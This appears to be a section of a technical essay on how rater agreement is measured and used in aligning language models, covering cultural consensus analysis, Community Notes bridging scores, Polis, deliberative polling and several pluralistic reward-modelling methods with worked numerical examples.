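To estimate how much each person knows without an answer key, the researcher first fills in a matrix with the share of matching answers for every pair of people, then corrects each entry for guessing by doubling it and subtracting 1. Suppose persons 1 and 2 match on 74 per cent of the questions, persons 1 and 3 on 70 per cent, and persons 2 and 3 on 65 per cent. The corrected entries are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $D_1^2=0.64$, so person 1 knows 80 per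 cent of the answers. The same steps give 60 per cent for person 2 and 50 per cent for person 3.

With more people, no set of competences will fit every pair exactly, so factor analysis finds the set whose products come closest to the corrected matrix. The first eigenvalue from this analysis measures how much of the pattern one answer key accounts for, and the second measures the strongest pattern left over, such as a split into two camps. By convention, researchers accept a single key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and nobody has a negative competence. They then reconstruct the key by weighting more competent people's answers more heavily. Using this method, Romney, Weller and Batchelder found that women in a Guatemalan city shared a key for which illnesses are contagious but not for which ones need "hot" or "cold" remedies.

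The threshold of three is fairly lenient. Suppose a pool contains two equal camps, everyone is equally competent in their own camp's answers, and the two keys agree on a share $s$ of the questions. The ratio of the eigenvalues then works out at

$$\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If the camps give opposite answers to a quarter of the questions, the ratio is exactly 3 and the pool counts as a single culture. If they differ on a tenth, the ratio is 9. A rater pool with a firm and lasting split over religion or politics could therefore pass the test, as long as most of the comparisons were about other things. Researchers can look for the second pattern whatever the ratio, and can run the analysis separately on contested questions.

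Even a very high ratio shows only that people learned the same answers. Americans tested on their state capitals would produce a very high ratio, and so would British drivers asked which side of the road to use, though nobody is born knowing either. Raters who had studied the same instruction manual would too. "Competence" here means how closely a person's answers match the group's, so a doctor who knew that an illness wasn't contagious would score below neighbours who shared the common belief that it was.

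The strongest agreement in any of the AI studies here has this local character. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, had native speakers score replies to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, such as social norms, proverbs and everyday habits. Other native speakers scored the replies to 75 of the questions, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for the Chinese raters, 0.86 for the Arab raters and 0.92 for the Japanese raters. That is about twice the level that Ali and colleagues found for toxicity within a gender or a political camp. The comparison is imperfect because *CARE* had only 18 raters in total, and the replies came from nine models of very different sizes, so some were probably much easier to fault. Still, the result fits cultural consensus theory, which would predict that people agree most where their community has taught them an answer.

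Evidence of a common human nature would be stronger if people from societies with little contact shared a single answer key on questions nobody had taught them to answer, and if the wording of those questions passed tests of measurement invariance. Online surveys about chatbots can't easily provide this evidence, because their participants already have the internet in common.

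## Deliberation and voting methods that look for agreement across divides

Survey researchers compare groups of people after they have answered. A bridging method builds that comparison into the score by rewarding support from people who usually disagree with each other. Developers who can't recruit raters in another country can still use a bridging method to stop a reply from winning on one group's votes alone. Other researchers change what people know before they answer, by briefing them or having them discuss the question.

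### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets users of the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm that decides which notes everyone sees. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

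$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n .$$

Here $\mu$ is how readily people in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is how lenient this rater is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both lie on the same side, so it accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score. The algorithm infers the scale from the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, although Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that it lines up closely with political ideology.

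Suppose nine left-wing raters are at −1 on the scale, one right-wing rater is at +1, and $\mu$ and all the rater intercepts are zero. The ten raters rate two notes.

| | Nine left-wing raters | One right-wing rater | Raw average | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Note Y | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Y has the higher raw average, but X has the higher intercept. For Y, $i_n - f_n$ must equal 1.0 to match the left-wing ratings and $i_n + f_n$ must equal 0.4 to match the right-wing rating, so $i_n$ is 0.7. This is the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, and it would be the same with 90 left-wing raters instead of nine.

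Real ratings often don't determine a note's intercept and factor. If only the nine left-wing raters had seen a note and all gave it 1.0, any intercept and factor with $i_n - f_n = 1$ would fit. To choose among these pairs, the algorithm adds a penalty for large values, which Wojcik and his co-authors set at 0.15 times the square of an intercept and 0.03 times the square of a factor. The pair with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.17 and a factor of about −0.83, so the algorithm attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. If the right-wing rater then also gives the note 1.0, the intercept rises to 0.96.

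One rater can therefore make a great difference. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the penalty also pulls new raters towards zero on the scale, so the algorithm treats people with little history as neutral. In the example, a newcomer placed at zero who rated the one-sided note 1.0 would raise the note's intercept to about 0.87, even if the newcomer was actually another left-wing rater, the tenth.

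To guard against careless and hostile raters, the 2022 version ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings, then worked out provisional verdicts and dropped raters whose early ratings had matched them less than 66 per cent of the time. These steps and a similar filter for people who wrote poor notes removed roughly half of the raters. The filters relied on verdicts that both camps had helped to reach, whereas InstructGPT's screening counted disagreement with the company's researchers against people.

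According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core algorithm still rates a note helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. These thresholds don't apply to the simplified numbers above, because in a real fit, $\mu$ and the rater intercepts account for part of every rating.

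### Whether bridging beats a plain vote

Before Twitter (now X) adopted bridging, it showed a note if at least 84 per cent of the note's ratings were "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues, most of whom worked there, compared the two rules in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the reduction was 22 per cent. Readers also found the bridging algorithm's notes more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

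The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the reduction, because the researchers used that survey to choose among eight algorithms. When they tested the chosen algorithm on new notes in April 2022, the reduction was about 26 per cent. This test included notes that scored too low for Twitter to show them, so the effect of published notes may be larger. The selected notes were picked for their appeal to both sides, but nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

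Agreement between camps doesn't make a note true, since both may make the same mistake. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. That is a good result, but raters can check official sources on that subject, and notes on what a politician meant by a remark would be a harder test.

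The two camps may also approve of a note for opposite reasons. Suppose a post says that a bill passed by two votes, and a note corrects the margin to twenty. Supporters of the bill might like the note because it shows how popular the bill was, and opponents because it shows how many legislators betrayed them, even if neither camp cares about accuracy. A high intercept rules out the explanation that one camp's tastes produced the approval, but a note that both camps liked for opposite reasons would also get a high intercept. X lets raters tick reasons for their ratings, such as biased language or poor sources, so researchers could check whether the two camps tick the same ones.

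### Polis and a public constitution

Polis is an online tool for large consultations. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software sorts them into groups that vote alike, and then looks for statements that every group supports. In *Polis: Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces* (2021), Christopher Small and colleagues define a group-informed consensus score for each statement,

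$$\prod_{g} \frac{1+A_g}{2+N_g},$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement and $A_g$ is the number who agreed. Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half until enough people have voted.

Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 90 per cent of the large group and 30 per cent of the small one accept a statement, it has 84 per cent support overall but scores only about 0.27. A statement that 55 per cent of each group accept scores about 0.30 and ranks higher. Like the note intercept, the score ignores group size. It penalises rejection by a single group more heavily than the intercept does, because multiplying by a number near zero gives a score near zero, however much support the statement has in other groups.

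Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write principles for a language model. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). In Constitutional AI, a model judges replies by a written list of principles, and its judgements replace many of the comparisons that raters would otherwise make. Anthropic's staff had written the company's own list, but for this project about 1,000 American adults proposed rules and voted on them, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The participants were broadly representative of the country but were chosen for some familiarity with AI chatbots.

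Polis found two groups of voters, who agreed on most statements. They split over whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, so neither rule went into the final list. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept the remaining statements with high scores, and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

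The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the model with the public constitution tended to recast the request in positive terms where the other refused.

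These results show that a usable model can be trained on a public list. They don't show that looking for agreement across groups improved the model, because the two lists also differed in authorship, wording and subject. Training a third model on the statements with the most votes overall would have tested that, though its list might have been much the same as the public one, since the two groups seldom disagreed.

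### Groups that deliberate first

Polis participants vote on one another's statements but don't argue. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator that works with written arguments. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who held that a consensus has authority when people could reach it by argument alone. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five.

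Each group received a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, based on the member's written opinion, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system produced a revised one in the same way. Unlike an ordinary reward model, which merges everyone's judgements during training, the Habermas Machine keeps the members' predicted preferences separate until an explicit rule combines them.

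Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants, so this isn't evidence that the machine would outperform a professional. Group members also reported their positions before and after deliberating, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. An analysis of the texts suggested that the revised statements gave critics in the minority more than proportional weight.

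The shift in positions is more interesting than the 56 per cent, because people can endorse a vague statement without changing their minds. But members may have shifted because they met an argument they hadn't considered, or they may have moved towards what looked like the group's view.

### Reasons or conformity

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers in private. The Habermas Machine's participants wrote privately and never met, which removes the fear of looking foolish, but they could still infer that a view shared by four other people probably has some merit.

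The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a few days of moderated small-group discussion and questions to experts. The participants then answer the same survey again in confidence, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus. At America in One Room, a 2019 event for just over 500 American voters, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from about 80 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about 60 to 20 per cent. A comparison group that stayed at home changed little, so events in the news don't explain the shifts.

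A comparison group at home can't show which part of a deliberation weekend changed people's minds. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer measured opinions at several points during a small Australian citizens' jury on a disputed coastal road. Most of the change came while jurors were taking in information, before their formal discussion. This suggests they weren't mainly yielding to one another, although a dozen jurors are too few to be sure.

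Comparing many small groups is a better way to test whether people are conforming or being persuaded. If they conform, views should converge within each group, but different groups should settle on different answers. If the information or arguments persuade them, separate groups should move in the same direction. Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. They found only faint signs of convergence within groups and no general tendency for groups to move towards the views of their more privileged members.

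This is fairly strong evidence against conformity within groups. It is weaker evidence that good reasons persuaded participants, because every group in a poll read the same briefing papers. A slanted paper would move all the groups in the same direction, much as one convincing false citation would mislead a thousand raters.

Developers could run a similar test on raters. They might show one group only how others had voted, show a second group only the reasons others gave, and ask both groups to judge a new pair of replies in private a week later. If the vote counts alone changed people's judgments as much as the reasons did, the new agreement would come more from conformity than from argument. A successful discussion could also reduce agreement among raters, as it would if the raters with opposite beliefs about the cancer patient's prognosis learned the truth.

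### Agreeing on what the question is about

Discussion can also help people who still disagree. In *Two Concepts of Agreement* (2002), the philosopher Christian List distinguishes agreement on an answer from agreement on what the question is about, which he calls meta-agreement. People who reach meta-agreement see the options as lying along one dimension. They may prefer different points on it, but each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

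Suppose one reply to the cancer patient gives survival figures at once, a second gives them after asking how much the patient wants to know, and a third leaves them out. Raters who all think the issue is how readily to give figures may differ on which reply is best, but none of them will rank the second one last. If all raters rank the replies this way, the median rater's favourite beats each alternative in a majority vote, and majorities can't form a cycle in which each reply loses to another. A rater who thinks the issue is whether to burden a sick person with questions might rank the second reply last. With enough such raters, majorities can form a cycle.

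For three options, researchers can measure meta-agreement as the largest share of people whose rankings fit one common order. That share is never below two-thirds. If all six rankings are equally common, each option comes last for a third of people, so any order fits the other two-thirds. A share of 70 per cent would therefore indicate almost no meta-agreement.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared participants' rankings before and after deliberative polls. The share of rankings that fitted a common ordering of the options rose after deliberation, most on issues people had thought little about and among participants who seemed to have deliberated most effectively. Participants didn't generally agree more on the answers afterward, so the rise wasn't a side effect of people coming to want the same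 thing.

Meta-agreement is a realistic aim for raters who will never agree on manners. If they share a dimension, developers can ask where each user stands on it instead of training one compromise into the model. But a common order doesn't prove that raters share an understanding. If the replies with more figures are also longer, a rater who cares about candour and another who cares about length will order the three replies the same way. Their orders will differ only when a short reply gives all the figures. The shared dimension may also come from the briefing papers, in which case people have learned the organiser's way of putting the question.

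### Training models on bridging scores

A bridging score can also replace the usual reward in training. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* and called it "reinforcement learning from community feedback" (RLCF). A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. A program would calculate the draft's intercept from the predicted ratings, and training would make drafts with high intercepts more likely. With the ten raters in the worked case, training on the intercept would teach a model to write notes like X, while training on the average rating would teach it to write notes like Y.

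The researchers, some of whom work on Community Notes, offered this as a proposal, not an experiment. They warned that a model trained only to raise the score would settle on safe, bland notes and might learn to write persuasive but wrong ones. They suggested also rewarding notes that use a new style or line of research.

Errors in predicting the smaller camp's ratings are another danger. In the worked case, the single right-wing rater counts for half of the intercept and each left-wing rater for an eighteenth, so an error in predicting the right-wing rating shifts the intercept nine times as much as the same error for one left-wing rater. The reward model also has the least data for predicting the right-wing rating. A language model under strong optimisation would tend to produce drafts that the reward model wrongly predicts the smaller camp will like.

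*Supernotes* (2025), by Soham De, Bakker, Jay Baxter and Martin Saveski, comes closest to a controlled test, though it used a predicted bridging score only to select notes, not to train the model that wrote them. A language model combined existing notes into many candidates, and a scoring model trained on millions of past ratings picked the one most likely to appeal to a varied set of users. People preferred that candidate to the best existing note 75.2 per cent of the time.

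X now uses a model trained on this kind of feedback. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, fine-tuned a version of the company's Grok model on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. In June 2026 the company's Community Writer, which includes this model, proposed 41 per cent of all notes and wrote 52 per cent of those X showed to everyone. Human raters still decided which notes to show. Miller and colleagues say the training drew on what people had previously found helpful, which could mean an intercept or a simpler measure.

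These shares don't isolate the effect of the training. The Community Writer also uses a standard version of Grok, rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, deletes notes after a few bad ratings, and chooses which posts to write about. On the largest feed, a filter let through only 17.1 per cent of posts, and coverage of the posts where people had written successful notes fell from 73.4 to 55.8 per cent. Many rejected posts were probably obscure, but raters must have been certain to disagree on some of them. Avoiding those posts raises the writer's success rate, regardless of how well its notes bridge divides on the rest.

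Li and Bakker studied an AI note writer that used prompts and web searches but was not trained on ratings. From November 2025 to January 2026 it posted 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with notes that people had written on the same posts. Left-wing, neutral and right-wing raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. In one version of the analysis, though, the advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 for left-wing and neutral raters and only about 0.01 for right-wing ones. X showed 13.07 per cent of the AI notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones, but the AI notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers the score. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher intercepts, averaging 0.21 against 0.18.

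The intercept can rise while the camps move further apart. If a revision raises the left's rating from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves the right's at 0.6, the midpoint rises from 0.70 to 0.75, but the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3. Anyone who trains on bridging scores should report each camp's ratings as well as the intercept.

Ratings alone also don't show a model why a note failed. In February 2026 X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the model was most likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. In 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion, the intercept rose most after someone had challenged the draft's main claim. This is some evidence that reasons, and not only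 a softer tone, can persuade both camps. These notes still reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, partly because too few people rated them.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for a method that doesn't involve bridging. The method trains on citations as a sign of which papers the scientific community values. Citations measure popularity, and a paper can collect thousands of them from one school of thought.

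### Missing divides, bland statements and the choice of options

Bridging methods correct only for divides that appear in the data. Suppose 80 per cent of the raters in each political camp are secular and 20 per cent are religious, and the secular raters give a note 1.0 while the religious raters give it 0.2. Both camps average 0.84, so a left–right scale explains none of the disagreement and the note's intercept is 0.84. The note therefore ranks above one that everybody rated 0.8, because secular raters outnumber religious raters in both camps.

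Researchers can add a second scale, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) does for Community Notes. Wojcik and colleagues had tried this on their early American data, but it reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. But a divide that hardly matters on average can still decide the ratings of a few notes. Adding scales cannot reveal a divide if everyone in the pool is on the same side of it. If the 90 votes for the gentler reply reflect one culture's manners, they probably came from both its left-wing and right-wing members, and a bridging score would make the reply look better supported than a plain count would.

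Vague statements also have an advantage in Polis. If 95 per cent of each of two groups agree that an AI should be helpful, that statement scores about 0.90. "An assistant should give survival figures only to patients who ask for them" might get 70 per cent agreement in each group and score 0.49, though developers would learn far more from it. It would be fairer to compare specific statements with each other, or to ask people to apply each statement to a few real conversations before voting. The Borda rule also favours replies that few people object to, but raters there compare complete replies, and a reply to a cancer patient has to include some specific content.

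Participants can only agree on statements that someone has put to them. In the constitution project, organisers supplied the first statements and moderated the rest, and each participant voted on only a few dozen. A statement's score also depends on when it was submitted. A late statement that wins all three of its votes in each of two groups scores 0.64, because each group's support is estimated at only four-fifths. An early statement with 85 per cent support in two large groups scores 0.72, even if the late one would have become more popular. Developers who sample replies from a single model may have even less variety to choose from. The Meta team found that few of its sampled sets included a reply with traditional values.

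## Reward models that separate shared from group-specific preferences

Some researchers train reward models to learn one part of the score from everybody's comparisons and another part from those of each group or person, instead of calculating a bridging score from people's ratings. If the shared part contained only what people agree on for good reasons, developers could extract essential agreement from ordinary preference data.

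An invented example shows why it will usually contain more. Two groups judge replies by accuracy $a$, length $\ell$ and directness $d$, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the scores

$$r_1 = 2a+\ell+d, \qquad r_2 = 2a+\ell-d .$$

Both groups value accuracy and are swayed by length, although nobody in either group would defend choosing a reply because it is longer. They differ over directness. The shared part of the scores is $2a+\ell$, which doesn't distinguish accuracy, a reason to prefer a reply, from length, a weakness in the raters' judgment. If an inaccurate reply is three units longer than an accurate one, 73 per cent of each group will choose the inaccurate reply. A developer who kept only what the groups share would keep that preference.

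### Borrowing from everyone to serve a small group

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, start from a practical problem. A small group supplies few comparisons, so a reward model trained on those alone is unreliable. They write group $u$'s score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \rangle ,$$

where $\phi$ is the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the prompt and reply. The matrix $B$ defines a small set of traits that all groups share, and $w_u$ holds the weights that group $u$ puts on them. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Training fits $B$ to everyone's comparisons at once. In principle, a trait that everybody cares about gets similar weights in every group.

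In practice the traits are hard to interpret. In the example, the two traits could be $2a+\ell+d$ and $2a+\ell-d$, with each group putting all its weight on a different one. They could also be $2a+\ell+2d$ and $2a+\ell-2d$, with each group putting three-quarters of its weight on one and one-quarter on the other. Both versions give the same scores, and in both, every trait combines accuracy and length.

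The baseline is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_u(x,y)\bigr] - \lambda\, D(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $D$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting model and $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving. Ignoring the penalty, if one language model gives two groups average scores of 5 and 1 and another gives them 3 and 2, MaxMin picks the second. It protects whichever group is worst off, and would do so even if the groups agreed on nothing. SharedRep-RLHF keeps this objective and changes only how developers estimate the scores.

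It isn't obvious what "worst off" means here, because comparisons show only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 5 to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but could stop it from counting as the worst-off group. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat protecting the worst-off person as a special case of limiting harm. They measure how much better a model does for each person than a coin toss between the two replies. Adding a constant to someone's scores therefore makes no difference, but people who choose more consistently still count as caring more.

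Mukherjee and colleagues simulated a majority and a minority group in two tasks. In one, a model continued film reviews. The majority preferred short text, while the minority's score was 70 per cent positive sentiment and 30 per cent brevity. In the other, a model solved school maths problems. Correctness made up 20 per cent of both groups' scores. The rest was brevity for the majority and step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score after training.

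| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the reviews, SharedRep did better at every share, but it stayed well below the 0.808 reached by a model trained on the true scores. On the maths problems, it did better only up to 10 per cent. At 15 and 20 per cent, MaxMin scored higher on this measure and the minority preferred its answers more often, although the paper's text describes SharedRep as dominating on minority preference. SharedRep's maths scores also tended to fall as the minority supplied more data, which is odd for a method meant to learn from that data.

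The paper's bound on the error in each group's scores can't hold in general. The bound shrinks as the whole dataset grows, even for a group that contributed almost nothing. But with as many traits as groups, each group can have a trait to itself, and other people's comparisons then carry no information about it. Both experiments had at least as many traits as groups, so the gains for small minorities are an empirical finding and don't follow from the bound.

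In the film reviews, the two groups shared a preference for brevity. Mukherjee and colleagues chose this trait to give the method something to exploit, and the result shows that a common taste can help a small group. But a preference for short text is as superficial as one for long text, and the method would have exploited a shared bias toward confident prose just as readily. The combined score rose from 0.590 to 0.687, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from a rise of 0.14 in positive sentiment or of 0.32 in brevity.

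Both methods also require knowing which group each comparison came from. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that developers often can't observe this, and derive limits on group sizes from the comparisons alone. If a reply wins only 30 per cent of its comparisons with some rival, for example, it can't be the favourite of more than 30 per cent of people. These limits don't show why people favour a reply.

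### A set of weights for each person

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do without groups. Their reward-feature model gives person $h$ the score

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi_\theta(x,y),\, w_h \rangle .$$

Training fits one set of features $\phi_\theta$ to all the raters together and a separate weight vector $w_h$ to each rater. For a new person, developers freeze the features and fit a new $w_h$ to a few of that person's comparisons. This step is ordinary logistic regression, so it is quick and needs little data.

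The researchers tested it on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training examples, using synthetic raters. They computed 13 features of each reply, including length and number of adverbs, and assigned each rater a like or dislike for each feature. The model received only the raters' choices and had to learn useful features from them. After 10 comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Two large language models given the same 10 examples did no better than chance.

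A more telling baseline fitted personal weights to features from a standard reward model, which was trained without telling raters apart. It did no better than using no personal weights. Pooled training had apparently discarded the information that distinguishes people. This is easiest to see in the most mixed pools, where as many raters like each feature as dislike it, so their choices cancel and the pooled labels contain nothing to learn.

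Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how well such a model will generalise. Some error remains however many comparisons each rater makes, and it disappears only as the number of raters grows. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater, which conflicts with the need for repeated answers from the same rater.

The new raters in this experiment came from the same population as the training raters and were built from the same 13 features. A reward-feature model might do much worse with people from elsewhere, because a weakness that all the training raters share can become part of its features. Suppose everyone in training weighs accuracy and length in the proportion two to one. The model can then fit them all with two features, $2a+\ell$ and directness. No weighting of these features gives $a$ alone, so the model can't represent a new rater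 who cares about accuracy and is indifferent to length.

Barreto and colleagues made a second test more realistic by using existing reward models, trained on human judgements, as raters. They left out one model at a time and predicted its choices after 50 examples. The reward-feature model matched or beat the baselines in most cases. To make the raters differ enough, though, the researchers removed every example on which two or fewer of the 8 or 10 models dissented from the majority, which excluded the near-unanimous cases that mattered for essential agreement.

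Personal weights can make it less urgent to settle whether agreement is essential. If 90 patients in 100 want the gentler reply and 10 want the blunter one, a model that has weights for each patient can satisfy all of them. But a person who has just received a cancer diagnosis won't rank 30 replies first, so the weights would have to come from earlier comparisons on other subjects. Those weights may not fit, since someone who likes blunt restaurant reviews may want a gentler prognosis.

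### Discounting labels that conflict with a global model

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, build a reward model for one country at a time. They start from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and use it as a stand-in for mainstream opinion. For each choice a local rater made, let $p$ be the probability that the global model gave to that choice. A filter drops labels with a high $p$, since the global model already predicts them. The remaining labels count in training with the weight

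$$W = \min\left(1,\ \Bigl(\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr)^{1/t}\right),$$

where $t$ is a setting close to 1. A label that the global model finds as likely as not counts in full. At $t=1$, one to which it gives a 5 per cent chance counts for a nineteenth of that.

The researchers justify the weights by assuming that a conflicting label reflects either a real cultural preference or a mistake, and that a mistake becomes the more likely explanation as the conflict grows. Whether it does depends on how common the conflicting preference is in a country. Suppose one label in ten is a random click, and consider only pairs where the global model gives one option a very high probability. If 1 per cent of attentive residents sincerely prefer the other option, about 6 per cent of labels will conflict with the model, and only 15 per cent of those will be sincere. If 40 per cent sincerely prefer it, 41 per cent of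 labels will conflict, and 88 per cent of those will be sincere. The formula gives the conflicting labels the same weight in both countries because it ignores how many residents chose the same way.

The global model can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a Canadian user asks whether they are too old to start learning Japanese. The rater preferred a reply that answered the question, but the global model gave a far higher score to one that opened as though the assistant were 58 and had always wanted to learn a language. At $t=1$, the rater's sensible choice would get about 0.002 times the weight of a normal label.

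Some large conflicts reflect bad replies, such as an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ends in stray program code. Others look like sincere preferences. For example, a South African rater asked whether rich people control the government and preferred a reply that treated the matter as complicated to one that offered a view, and that label has a weight of one quarter.

Weighting can cancel or even reverse a sincere local majority. Suppose 100 people in a country where patients expect the figures first compare the two replies to the cancer patient, and 90 choose the blunter one. The global model, trained elsewhere, gives the gentler reply a 90 per cent chance. Each vote for the blunter reply then counts as a ninth of a vote, so the 90 votes count as 10, and the 10 votes for the gentler reply count in full. A reward model fitted to these votes would score the replies equally. If only 80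 people had chosen the blunter reply, the reward model would favour the gentler one. With weighting alone, a local majority that disagrees with the global model prevails only if it is more lopsided than the global model's prediction.

The filter has the opposite fault. If only 10 of the 100 residents had chosen the blunter reply, the filter would drop the other 90 votes because the global model already predicted them, and the country's reward model would learn the minority's preference.

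Oh and colleagues tested the method on PRISM data from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. The table shows how well versions of an OpenAssistant reward model predicted new raters' choices, averaged over the countries.

| Treatment of local labels | All choices | Choices that conflict with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All count equally | 62.1% | 27.4% |
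| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Both, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering and weighting correct each other's faults, but together they beat using all the labels by about half a point, or 1.3 points with tuned settings. Part of the 1.3-point gain may come from choosing the settings that scored best on the same measure. With Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, weighting alone did about as well as using all the labels, and adding the filter made the predictions slightly worse. The method did better at matching national survey answers, raising a similarity measure from 83.0 to 89.7, but the researchers excluded New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there.

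They warn that a high score on the conflicting choices may mean the model has learned extreme or careless labels. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the fall to 18.2 per cent whether weighting removed mistakes or sincere opinions. Asking raters to repeat the choices that received the lowest weights would help distinguish the two. If raters make the same choices a month later and others from their country agree, the weighting is discounting a real preference.

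### Features that predict equally well in every group

Invariant learning makes a different use of groups. It divides data into environments, such as hospitals or years, and keeps only the features that predict equally well in all of them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Martin Arjovsky and colleagues look for features $\Phi$ that allow one predictor $v$ to be the best possible in every environment $e$ at once:

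$$\min_{\Phi,\,v} \sum_e R_e(v\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \in \arg\min_{v'} R_e(v'\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e ,$$

where $R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested the idea on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to predict whether a digit was below five, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 per cent in the test. An ordinary model relied on colour and scored 17 per cent. The invariant model relied mostly on shape, because the usefulness of colour varied between the training environments, and scored 67 per cent. The best possible score from shape was 75 per cent.

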